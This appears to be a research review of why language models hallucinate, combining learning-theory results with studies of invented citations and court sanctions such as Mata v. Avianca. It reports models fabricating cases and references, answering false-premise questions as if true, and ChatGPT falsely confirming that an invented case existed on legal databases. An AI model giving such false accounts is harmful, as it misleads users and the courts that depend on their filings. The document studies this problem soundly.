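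They concede that the amount of data required can be enormous. It grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and a 27-character alphabet allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. They also show that no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions about language.

For a training set of fixed size, the memorizing program's error rate is at most the missing mass, which Kalai and Vempala's bound also depends on. Suzuki and colleagues don't show that the error rate is small for any real model.

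### Learning from an endless stream of examples

Other proofs concern what a learner can eventually achieve from true examples alone. Mark Gold introduced this setting in 1967, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan adapted it to systems that generate text in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024).

A "language" here is any set of valid strings, so it can represent the set of all true statements. The learner has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the true language. An adversary reveals strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every string in it. The learner is never shown invalid strings and gets no feedback on its guesses.

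Gold's task was identification, which means naming the true language correctly from some point on. This is usually impossible, and a simplified version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example shows why. The candidate languages are the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set containing that integer and everything above it.

The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and above". The learner must eventually guess this, because it might be the true language. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and above", then reveals −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary will have revealed every integer, so the true language is "all integers", but the learner will have guessed wrong infinitely often.

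Generation is easier, because the learner only has to produce new valid strings. In this example, it can name a number larger than any it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is eventually possible for every numbered list of infinite languages. After *t* examples, their method works as follows:

1. Take the first *t* candidates and discard any that lacks a string the adversary has revealed.
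2. Mark a remaining candidate as "critical" if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list.
3. Output a new string from the last critical candidate.

If a candidate before the true language *K* lacks some string in *K*, the learner discards it once the adversary reveals that string. After a finite number of steps, all the remaining candidates before *K* contain *K*, so *K* is critical from then on. The last critical candidate is then either *K* or a later one that lies inside *K*, so its strings are valid.

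The learner can't determine when it has reached this point. The theorem describes behavior in the limit and doesn't bound the number of errors before then.

This success is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's result that a model can rarely guess unseen arbitrary facts, as another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples helps to show. Each candidate language consists of an endless, evenly spaced sequence of numbers plus a finite set of stray numbers. The learner takes the two largest numbers it has seen and continues their spacing. It may be wrong at first, but once all the strays have appeared, its outputs will soon all be valid. The strays resemble arbitrary facts. The learner can't predict them, but it doesn't have to, because it can continue the pattern instead.

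A model answering a user's question may not be free to choose an output it knows is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages, both of which include every string that begins with *a*. One also includes the strings of odd length that begin with *b*, and the other includes those of even length. A learner that chooses its own output can always produce strings that begin with *a*. But the adversary can show any finite number of these strings before asking for one that begins with *b*, and the learner must then guess whether its length should be odd or even.

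The learner still succeeds in the limit, because the adversary must eventually reveal a string beginning with *b*. This example resembles an ordinary factual question, since the learner can't answer reliably until it has seen the relevant information.

### Validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may avoid errors by retreating to smaller and smaller parts of the true language. They asked whether a generator could avoid errors without this retreat, and Kalavasis and colleagues showed that it usually can't. Kalavasis and colleagues require "breadth", meaning that the generator must eventually be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. They prove that no generator in a broad class can have breadth and produce only valid strings if the true language is impossible to identify. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time.

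For example, suppose a generator has seen the integers from 0 to 100. If it can output −1, it could be wrong, because the true set may be only the integers from 0 up. If it can't, it lacks breadth when the true set is all integers.

The general proof shows that a perfect generator could be used to identify the true language. If the generator could produce every valid string it had not seen and nothing else, a learner could compare the generator's possible outputs with each candidate language, checking more strings at every step. The learner would eventually settle on the true language, which contradicts the assumption that identification is impossible.

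This trade-off resembles the one in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, where a calibrated model must generate statements that weren't in its training data. But Kalavasis and colleagues don't bound the error rate. A generator fails their test if it gives any invalid string even a one-in-a-trillion chance, so their result is little help in estimating how often a chatbot will answer a factual question wrongly.

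Relaxing breadth to let the generator miss a finite number of valid strings still leaves the task impossible if its range of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. Adding labelled examples of invalid strings, however, makes validity and breadth compatible for every numbered list of languages.

A generator can also avoid errors by giving up only part of its breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of the true language over time. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half first.

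### Allowing some errors forever

Panigrahi and colleagues then ask what becomes possible if a generator keeps making errors indefinitely, but at a limited rate. They define this rate as the long-run share of steps with wrong output. A generator that errs only at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate is zero.

They prove that some collections of languages can be generated with an error rate of zero but not with only finitely many errors. They also find a strict hierarchy, in which every rate above zero is the lowest that any generator can guarantee for some collection. For another collection, the adversary can stop any given generator from ever producing a valid string.

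A generator that repeats itself can have a low error rate even if many of its distinct statements are false. For example, if it outputs each new valid string nine times and then one new invalid string, its error rate is 10%, but half of its distinct strings are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove a similar hierarchy for generators that are not allowed to repeat themselves.

These are true error rates, but they apply only to uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list. For any collection that can be listed this way, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method eventually stops making errors. Since computer programs can be numbered, an uncountable collection must include languages that no program can recognize. The hierarchy doesn't estimate how often a model will answer an ordinary question wrongly.

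### Why error-free examples are not enough

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) studies the hallucination rate that Kalai and Vempala used and shows that true training data can't guarantee a low rate without some assumption about the facts.

Suppose a developer must choose between two models, one that writes only about Ben and one that writes only about Carla. The training data is true, but it is all about Ana, so it doesn't show which model is truthful. Whatever rule the developer uses, there is a possible set of facts for which one model is always wrong, the other is never wrong, and the rule picks the wrong one at least half the time.

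The data in this example is irrelevant to the choice, so Wu and colleagues also prove a version where the data covers both models' subjects. Numbers between 0 and 1 represent statements. One model picks numbers at random from the lower half, and the other picks from the upper half. In one possible world, every statement in the lower half is true, along with a large but finite number of statements scattered across the upper half. In the other world, the halves are reversed.

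The training data comes equally from both halves, so a finite sample looks much the same in either case. But a model that picks from the half with only scattered truths is almost certain to be wrong every time. Any rule for choosing between the models can have at least about a one-in-three chance of picking the wrong one.

This impossibility result applies only when the developer must choose from a fixed set of models, so it doesn't cover a model that only repeats its training examples. Wu and colleagues prove that a model can safely go beyond its examples if the facts belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of patterns is.

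That assumption suits systematic facts better than arbitrary ones. If birthdays follow no pattern, the VC dimension equals the number of people, so learning them takes a number of examples on that scale. Wu and colleagues' 100% error rate is a worst case over possible facts, and it doesn't predict the error rate on ordinary questions.

### Detecting hallucinations automatically

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study whether a program can detect hallucination in a language model. The detector sees an endless stream of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement is always correct.

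They prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections of languages where identification is possible. A detector that has identified the true language can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can run it on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. The learner rejects any candidate that the detector flags as containing false statements or that lacks a true statement from the examples.

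An example with the integers shows how detection fails. Suppose a model can output any integer. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports hallucination, which it eventually must, because the valid outputs may be only the integers from 0 up. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues until the next such report, then reveals −2, and so on. In the end every integer is valid, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector reported hallucination infinitely often.

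Labelled false statements solve this problem. Suppose the stream eventually includes every possible statement, marked true or false. The detector only has to check whether the model would produce any statement marked false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually appear in the stream, and the detector will be right from then on. This method works for every numbered list of languages.

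Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback, which can mark bad answers as well as good ones. They leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs, so the result guarantees success only in the limit. The result also concerns judging everything a model might say. Checking one statement can be much easier, since a program can look up a cited case in a database without knowing what else is true.

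## Whether the bounds explain invented citations

A quick database search shows whether a case exists. A model should also learn easily that it exists, because lawyers and scholars repeat references so often. Kalai and Vempala make this argument about articles and books. There are far fewer articles than training documents, and authors want attention, so each reference should appear many times. Even when nobody cites a paper, its author usually lists it on a CV and several indexes include it. The main exceptions are papers too new for anyone to have mentioned. The training data would then lack very few references, so Kalai and Vempala see "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles".

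Models invent references anyway. Four explanations are plausible:

- The model has too little memory for works that few texts mention. Kalai and Vempala suggest this themselves, since a model's parameters must store much more than titles.
- Despite their argument, many works appear in the training data only once or never.
- Users ask which case supports a point, and the training data seldom connects that case with that point.
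- The request has no true answer, so the model can only avoid error by abstaining or correcting the user.

### How many invented references the bound predicts

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, collected data on 1.92 million papers published up to 2019, which allows a rough estimate. The median paper has 7 citations, and 37% of papers have two or fewer. The averages are much higher, at about 25 in mathematics and 45 in biology, because a few papers have thousands.

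Suppose that every paper with two citations or fewer appears exactly once in the training data, and that the average paper appears 25 times. Every 100 papers then account for 2,500 references in the data, 37 of them to papers that appear once. The monofact rate for references is about 1.5%, so a calibrated model would have to invent about 1.5% of the references it writes. This estimate is probably too high, since a paper with two citations should appear at least twice.

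Citations to court opinions are similarly unequal. Smith, in *The Web of Law*, found that a few American cases have many citations and the vast majority very few. According to Smith's figures, quoted in beSpacific's *Study Reveals Extremely Limited Scope of Legal Citations*, the 1,000 most cited of more than 4 million cases get about 80% of all citations. Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedent*, report that 10% of the published opinions in their sample were never cited. If each uncited opinion appears in the training data only once, as its own text, and the average opinion gets ten mentions, the monofact rate for cases is about 1%.

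Measured rates are much higher. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search tools for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Half the requests were for "recent and influential" work and half for "seminal and foundational" work, and each model answered every request three times. Naser then looked up the 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and scored the best match for each from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year.

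Naser counts every reference that scores below 80 as hallucinated, which gives rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. But in a check of 75 references with scores from 65 to 79, 71 turned out to be real. Counting that group as real gives a better estimate of how many references don't exist:

| Model | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
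| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten | 41.7% | 17.4% |

Even the lower figures are slightly too high, because 8 of 75 sampled references that scored below 65 were also real. That would put the overall rate at about 16%, roughly ten times what the bound predicts. (The checker was another language model with web search, so it may have made mistakes too.)

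The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because requests about specialized subjects tend to call for works that the training data mentions less often. But Naser's subjects all have large literatures, and a model could have answered many of the requests with well-known papers. The missing mass of references is too small to explain why the model didn't use them.

### The parts of an invented citation

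In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers submitted an invented opinion that itself cited invented cases. One of them was:

*Zicherman v. Korean Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008)

| Part | Does it follow a rule? | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| F.3d with a federal appeals court | Yes, this reporter publishes those courts' opinions | Yes |
| Volume 516 with 2008 | Yes, volume numbers rise with the date | Yes |
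| A passenger's name against an airline's | Partly, because disputes about flights often have such names | Plausible |
| These parties with volume 516, page 1237 | No | No |

An Eleventh Circuit opinion from 2008 does appear at 516 F.3d 1237, but it is *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*. The Supreme Court decided a real *Zicherman* case against the same airline in 1996, reported at 516 U.S. 217, so the invented citation has the real case's volume number but a different reporter.

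A model that has learned all the rules but not the page where an opinion begins has almost no chance of guessing it, though a wrong guess looks just like a right one. The *Federal Reporter* went from volume 516 in 2008 to volume 925 in 2019, or about 37 volumes a year. Each volume has at least 1,300 pages, so an opinion from 2008 could begin on any of about 48,000 pages.

Invented academic references have the same structure. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and got one whose author surnames, journal and part of the title came from real publications, but whose volume and page numbers were invented. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), quotes the head of a reference-checking company who calls these "Frankenstein" citations.

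The names in such references also tend to be common in the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matched names in non-existent references to real researchers, and found that those researchers had published 69% more than the ones named in comparable real references. We would expect this if a model fills gaps with probable names. The finding doesn't explain why the model had gaps to fill, or why it filled them instead of naming a work it had stored.

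### Works that few texts mention

If rarity in the training data is the cause, models should make more errors about obscure works. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested this for American case law in *Large Legal Fictions*. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions. On questions with a recorded answer, such as who wrote the majority opinion, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. These models are long out of date, but the pattern of their errors is still useful.

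All four models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases. Part of this difference comes from the number of possible answers. When a model has to name the court that decided a case, the reporter in the citation narrows the answer to one court for Supreme Court cases, 13 for appeals court cases and 94 for district court cases.

Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other avoids this problem. The models made fewer errors about cases that were more central to the citation network, and for three of the models, errors dropped sharply above the 90th percentile of centrality. But the models made more errors about the D.C. Circuit's cases than about any other circuit's, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court.

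Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern for academic papers. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. They measured error as the share of all names in the real and generated lists that appeared in only one list. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for every model. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude.

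The prompt didn't allow "I don't know", so an assistant that can decline to answer should do better. The models also imitated typical author lists. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

Models also make fewer citation errors on familiar topics. In an experiment Naser cites, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write literature reviews about mental health. It invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. On the stricter of Naser's two measures, the ten models had an error rate of 27% in AI research and 50% in structural engineering.

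#### Too little data or too little memory

Limited memory and a long tail of rare works both predict more errors about obscure works. If the only problem were works missing from the training data, errors should nearly disappear once a work has a handful of mentions. Limited memory should cause errors well beyond that point, because a model may need hundreds of exposures to store a fact.

The second pattern is closer to what researchers have found. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the odds of an error fall by about a third each time a paper's citation count doubles, and they keep falling for papers with thousands of citations.

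Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and looked up all 100. Nineteen did not exist. The average scores imply that 17 were right in every detail and the other 64 were real papers with some details wrong. Among the 81 real papers, the references became more accurate as citations increased, and they were nearly word for word above about 1,000 citations. (Niimi also reports that the more cited half of the 100 scored higher, but this comparison is partly circular. An invented paper has no citations, so it falls into the less cited half automatically.)

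Rarity in the training text may still matter for the most obscure papers. Zhong and colleagues searched two open collections of training text for each paper's title together with its first author. On average, they found almost no mentions of papers with four citations or fewer, which casts doubt on Kalai and Vempala's assumption that indexes and CVs make up for a lack of citations. However, the search would miss any mention that differed in capitalization or punctuation, so the true counts are probably higher.

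The theorem is also limited because a user can ask who wrote a paper that no document from the source would ever mention. Such a paper adds nothing to the missing mass.

In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini invented fewer references than the smaller GPT-5-nano, and Llama 4 Maverick fewer than the smaller Llama 4 Scout. This fits the limited-memory explanation, but a model can also improve by being more cautious. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer than half as many references as the older GPT-4o-mini, and its real references were to more heavily cited works, with a median of 1,036 citations compared with 743. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Claude Haiku 3.5 on both measures, so newer models are not always better.

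#### Stored but not recalled

Some of these errors may involve works the model has stored. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same titles and asked it to choose among four author lists for each. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing, although it could name almost none of those authors unaided.

The three wrong lists were teams from the same field, so the model might have chosen correctly just from knowing who works on what. In a harder version, each wrong list differed from the right one by a single author, and the scores hardly changed. That control may be weak, because if the wrong lists replaced different authors, the right list would share the most names with the others, and a model could pick it without knowing the paper.

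The best evidence comes from a version in which one author in each wrong list was replaced with an actual collaborator of the first author. Scores fell but stayed far above chance, so GPT-4o had apparently stored something about these papers that it could not produce when asked. None of the four explanations covers this, but it matches the gap between storage and recall that Calderon and colleagues found for facts from Wikipedia.

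Naser's repeated requests also suggest that models have some information that distinguishes real references from invented ones. References that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real publication 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave at least twice.

This fits poorly with a strict reading of Guo and Li's theorem, in which a model with too little memory gives some false statements the same score as facts. If models wrote references according to such scores, the invented ones should recur as often as the real ones. But the theorem is about judging statements rather than writing them, and it treats all facts as equally common, while the references that recur are likely to be famous.

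### Which case supports a point

Lawyers usually want a case that supports a particular point, not just confirmation that a case exists. The connection between a case and a point can be rare even if the case is well known.

Suppose other opinions cite a case 12 times, nine times for the same rule and once each for three other rules. The case isn't a monofact, because it has 12 mentions. But three of those mentions each connect it with a rule that no other mention does, so the monofact rate for these connections is 25%. The bound could therefore be much higher for "this case supports this rule" than for "this case exists". How much higher depends on how often lawyers cite a case for the same rule, which citation counts don't measure.

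These connections are not completely arbitrary, because a model that had retained an opinion could work out what it supports.

Dahl and colleagues gave models of the time 5,000 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which one cited the other, and asked whether the two agreed. The models were wrong close to 50% of the time, while a program that always answered "agree" would have been wrong 43% of the time.

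They also asked for each case's central holding. No database records the right answers, so they asked every question twice and used GPT-4 to check for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be false. The models gave contradictory answers for at least 63% of holdings. The true error rate could be higher, because two consistent answers can both be wrong.

These results show that the models had learned little about what cases decided, but they don't explain why a model would invent a case. A model that hasn't learned which case supports a rule could misdescribe a real case as supporting it. To fabricate a citation, it must also name a case it hasn't stored. Rare connections therefore explain why a model has to guess, but they account for misdescribed citations better than for fabricated ones.

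### Requests with no true answer

Sometimes no case supports the point a lawyer wants to make. Kalai and Vempala give a fanciful example of the same problem, a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". It has no true continuation. People rarely write a sentence like that and then admit they don't know how it ends, so a model that imitates them will supply names.

When a request has no true answer, any answer the model gives is false, so its error rate on these requests equals how often it answers them. If 10% of all requests have no true answer and the model answers 80% of those, at least 8% of its responses are false. More training data or memory helps only if it makes the model better at detecting these requests.

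Dahl and colleagues tested this with two kinds of question that had false premises. They asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, and they asked what year a case was overruled when no court had overruled it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 often answered as if the premise were true. Llama 2 almost always rejected the premise, but often on the false ground that the case or judge did not exist.

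Many invented references can't have this cause. Niimi asked for papers on subjects such as diffusion models, and Naser asked for biomedical research. Both requests have thousands of correct answers, yet the models still made up papers. Court filings may be different, because a lawyer with a weak argument is more likely to ask for a precedent that doesn't exist.

Requests for recent work fall in between. True answers exist, but some are too new to be in the training data, which is the exception Kalai and Vempala allowed for. In Naser's audit, all ten models made more errors when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones. The size of the gap is uncertain. Naser reports error rates of 74% for recent references and 55% for seminal ones, but both are higher than the 42% rate for all references, so they can't describe the full dataset.

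Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained one. Naser concludes that prompts cause models to invent references and that the behaviour is not intrinsic. But a response without references can't contain invented ones, so the result supports the narrower conclusion that these models write formal references only on request.

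### Non-existent references in published papers

Experiments measure a model's output directly, but counts from finished papers are taken after people have mixed the model's references with their own and checked some of them.

The largest count, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues used the failure rate before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. In August 2025 the excess was:

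| Archive | Share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles in medicine and biology) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, these archives gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. The method can't identify which references a model invented, and anything else that made references harder to find after 2022 would raise the estimate. But the excess was larger in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which makes chatbots the most likely cause. Most of the affected papers had only a few such references, so a small group of careless authors can't explain the increase.

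Other counts give the share of papers with at least one non-existent reference:

- Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a publication that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, and the true share is probably higher because they didn't check the rest by hand.
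- Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked every paper from four computing conferences. They found no such references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 were real papers with reworded titles.
- GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported 100 invented references in about 51 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

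Peer review removes few non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85% of these references were still there.

These rates per reference are far below Naser's, but the models weren't necessarily more accurate. A rate of 0.4% could arise if authors took 4% of their references from a model that invents one in ten, or 2% from a model that invents one in five. Some of the models probably had search tools. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that AI search and research assistants may be responsible. We can therefore learn little about the cause of invented citations from finished papers, though they do show how far the problem has spread.

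The experiments may be out of date, because none of them used a model released in the second half of 2026, and wholly invented references may already be rarer. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to cite a wholly invented paper, but its references consistently had wrong authors, extra words in the titles and invalid identifiers. We would expect this pattern from a model that has memorized works imperfectly.

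### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence points to imperfect memory or recall of works that the training data does mention. It is indirect, because nobody outside the companies knows how often a commercial model saw a given reference. Four comparisons would be more decisive:

| Comparison | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Models of different sizes, trained on the same open data and tested on works with the same number of mentions | If larger models make fewer errors about works with several mentions, memory is the limit. If most errors at every size concern works the data lacks, the long tail is |
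| A request for a named case's citation, and a request for a case that supports a rule, using the same cases | More errors on the second request would favour rare connections between cases and rules. The errors should mostly be real cases that don't support the rule |
| Similar requests with and without a true answer | If nearly all invented cases come from requests with no true answer, neither data nor memory is the main problem |
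| The same reference as an open question and as a multiple-choice question | A large gap would mean that the model stored the reference but could not recall it |

The first comparison is already possible. Zhong and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, along with other collections, but they tested other models on the papers. Asking OLMo models of several sizes the same questions would show, whenever a model got a paper's authors wrong, how many times that paper had appeared in its training text.

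## Fabricated citations in court filings

The court record in *Mata v. Avianca* includes a lawyer's exchange with ChatGPT, so we can see which requests led to invented cases.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

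Steven Schwartz, who wrote the reply, had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT instead, assuming it was "like a super search engine". In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) quoted his requests. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused), and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made up cases to match.

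Castel did not say whether any real case supported the argument. If none did, ChatGPT's only correct response was to say so. If one did, ChatGPT failed to connect it with the argument.

Six of the invented cases came with text from the supposed opinions. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* starts with a claim over one man's death and then turns into a claim by another man, whom the airline had refused to board because the flight was overbooked. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion also cites other cases, and its citations include all four of the faults that people call hallucinated citations:

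| Citation in the invented opinion | What Castel found | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | No such case | Fabricated case |
| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | A case with this name exists, but at 330 F.3d 111 and from a different court | Wrong details |
| *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, 525 U.S. 155 (1999) | A real case, but the quoted words are not in it | Invented quotation |
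| *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir. 2000) | A real case about lawyers' misconduct, which does not discuss the bankruptcy point | Misdescribed case |

ChatGPT seems to have stored parts of real citations. It kept the volume number of *BDC 56* but changed the reporter, as it did with *Zicherman*. For *Holliday*, *Hyatt v. North Central Airlines* and *Petersen v. Iran Air*, it invented the case names, but a real decision by the same court appears at the cited volume and page. The page and court would seldom both match by chance, so these errors look more like faulty recall than a complete lack of information.

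The lawyers had several chances to discover the fabrications. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, read it for style and looked up none of the cases. Schwartz confirmed two cases through his research service but could not find *Varghese*. After Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not locate most of the cases, the court ordered copies from Mata's lawyers, who filed excerpts generated by ChatGPT. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and received the answer that it existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two major legal databases.

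Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge they had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Castel added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the facts soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting decisions like this one in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026. On 10 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in his collection, about two thirds, came from the United States. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

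Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions where the use of AI remained an allegation. Each entry is a decision rather than a filing or a citation, so the single entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

An entry doesn't necessarily mean the lawyer was punished, either. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, such as a suspension. The median amount in the 158 entries that listed a sum of money was $3,000.

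The database has categories for fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases, but a wrong page number in an otherwise correct citation is hard to attribute to AI. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges left typos and sloppy citations out of their list of faults because carelessness could explain them.

Charlotin's count of decisions fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which he largely attributes to better models and tools. The fall may be smaller than these figures suggest, because he keeps adding older decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but his fourth-quarter count had reached only 117, so some of the new entries were from earlier quarters. Courts also take months to respond to a bad filing, so the latest decisions partly reflect how people used earlier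 chatbots.

Over a longer period the numbers have risen steeply. Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. Some of the jump in 2025 may be because Charlotin started the database that year. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and report that the number grows every year.

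### Who submits these filings

People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59%, and lawyers for 39%. Most of the rest involve experts, judges or prosecutors.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn, at Stanford, looked up the firms involved in 114 American decisions from the database, dated June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the decisions and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

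Small firms may be more likely to file invented cases because they have less staff to check citations and cheaper research subscriptions, as in *Mata*. But Pfefferkorn does not compare these figures with the share of all court filings that small firms write. If they wrote 90% of filings, we would expect them to write a similar share of those with invented cases. Likewise, ChatGPT could top the list just because more lawyers use it.

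### Why no error rate follows

To turn the counts into an error rate, we would need to know how many filings people prepare with AI and how many errors go unnoticed. A thousand bad filings would be 1% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.01% of 10 million.

*A Typology of Typos*, by Sobel, Liu and Park, avoided the problem by looking for invalid case citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025, whether or not anyone had complained about the filings. They detected no spike, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Roughly 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots became common.

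Their result is compatible with thousands of invented cases. Suppose a year's filings contain a million citations, 60,000 of them defective because of human error. Another 1,000 invented cases would raise the rate from 6.0% to 6.1%, which would be easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues measured an increase of about two percentage points in SSRN papers. An increase that large would take the legal rate to almost 8% and would probably be noticed, but the much smaller increase they measured in bioRxiv papers might not be.

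Sobel, Liu and Park also found it very hard to distinguish hallucinations from human errors at scale. Researchers with millions of filings can't ask each lawyer what happened, as a court investigating a single brief can.

### Three decisions from 2026

A federal court in Texas sanctioned a lawyer for suing without a minimal investigation of the client's claims. The lawyer appealed, and a colleague filed a brief that nobody had checked. Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief. For example, the brief cited a decision as reversing a sanctions award when it had affirmed one.

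The colleague first blamed the false quotations on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on three free websites and found none of the quotations there. She admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly, and the court fined her $2,500. According to a passage that Vaquill quotes, the court would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

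In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer appealed his client's prison sentence to the Sixth Circuit. The judges became suspicious because the file name of his brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI product. They found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also said that an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence for playing a leading role in a crime, when that decision had upheld it.

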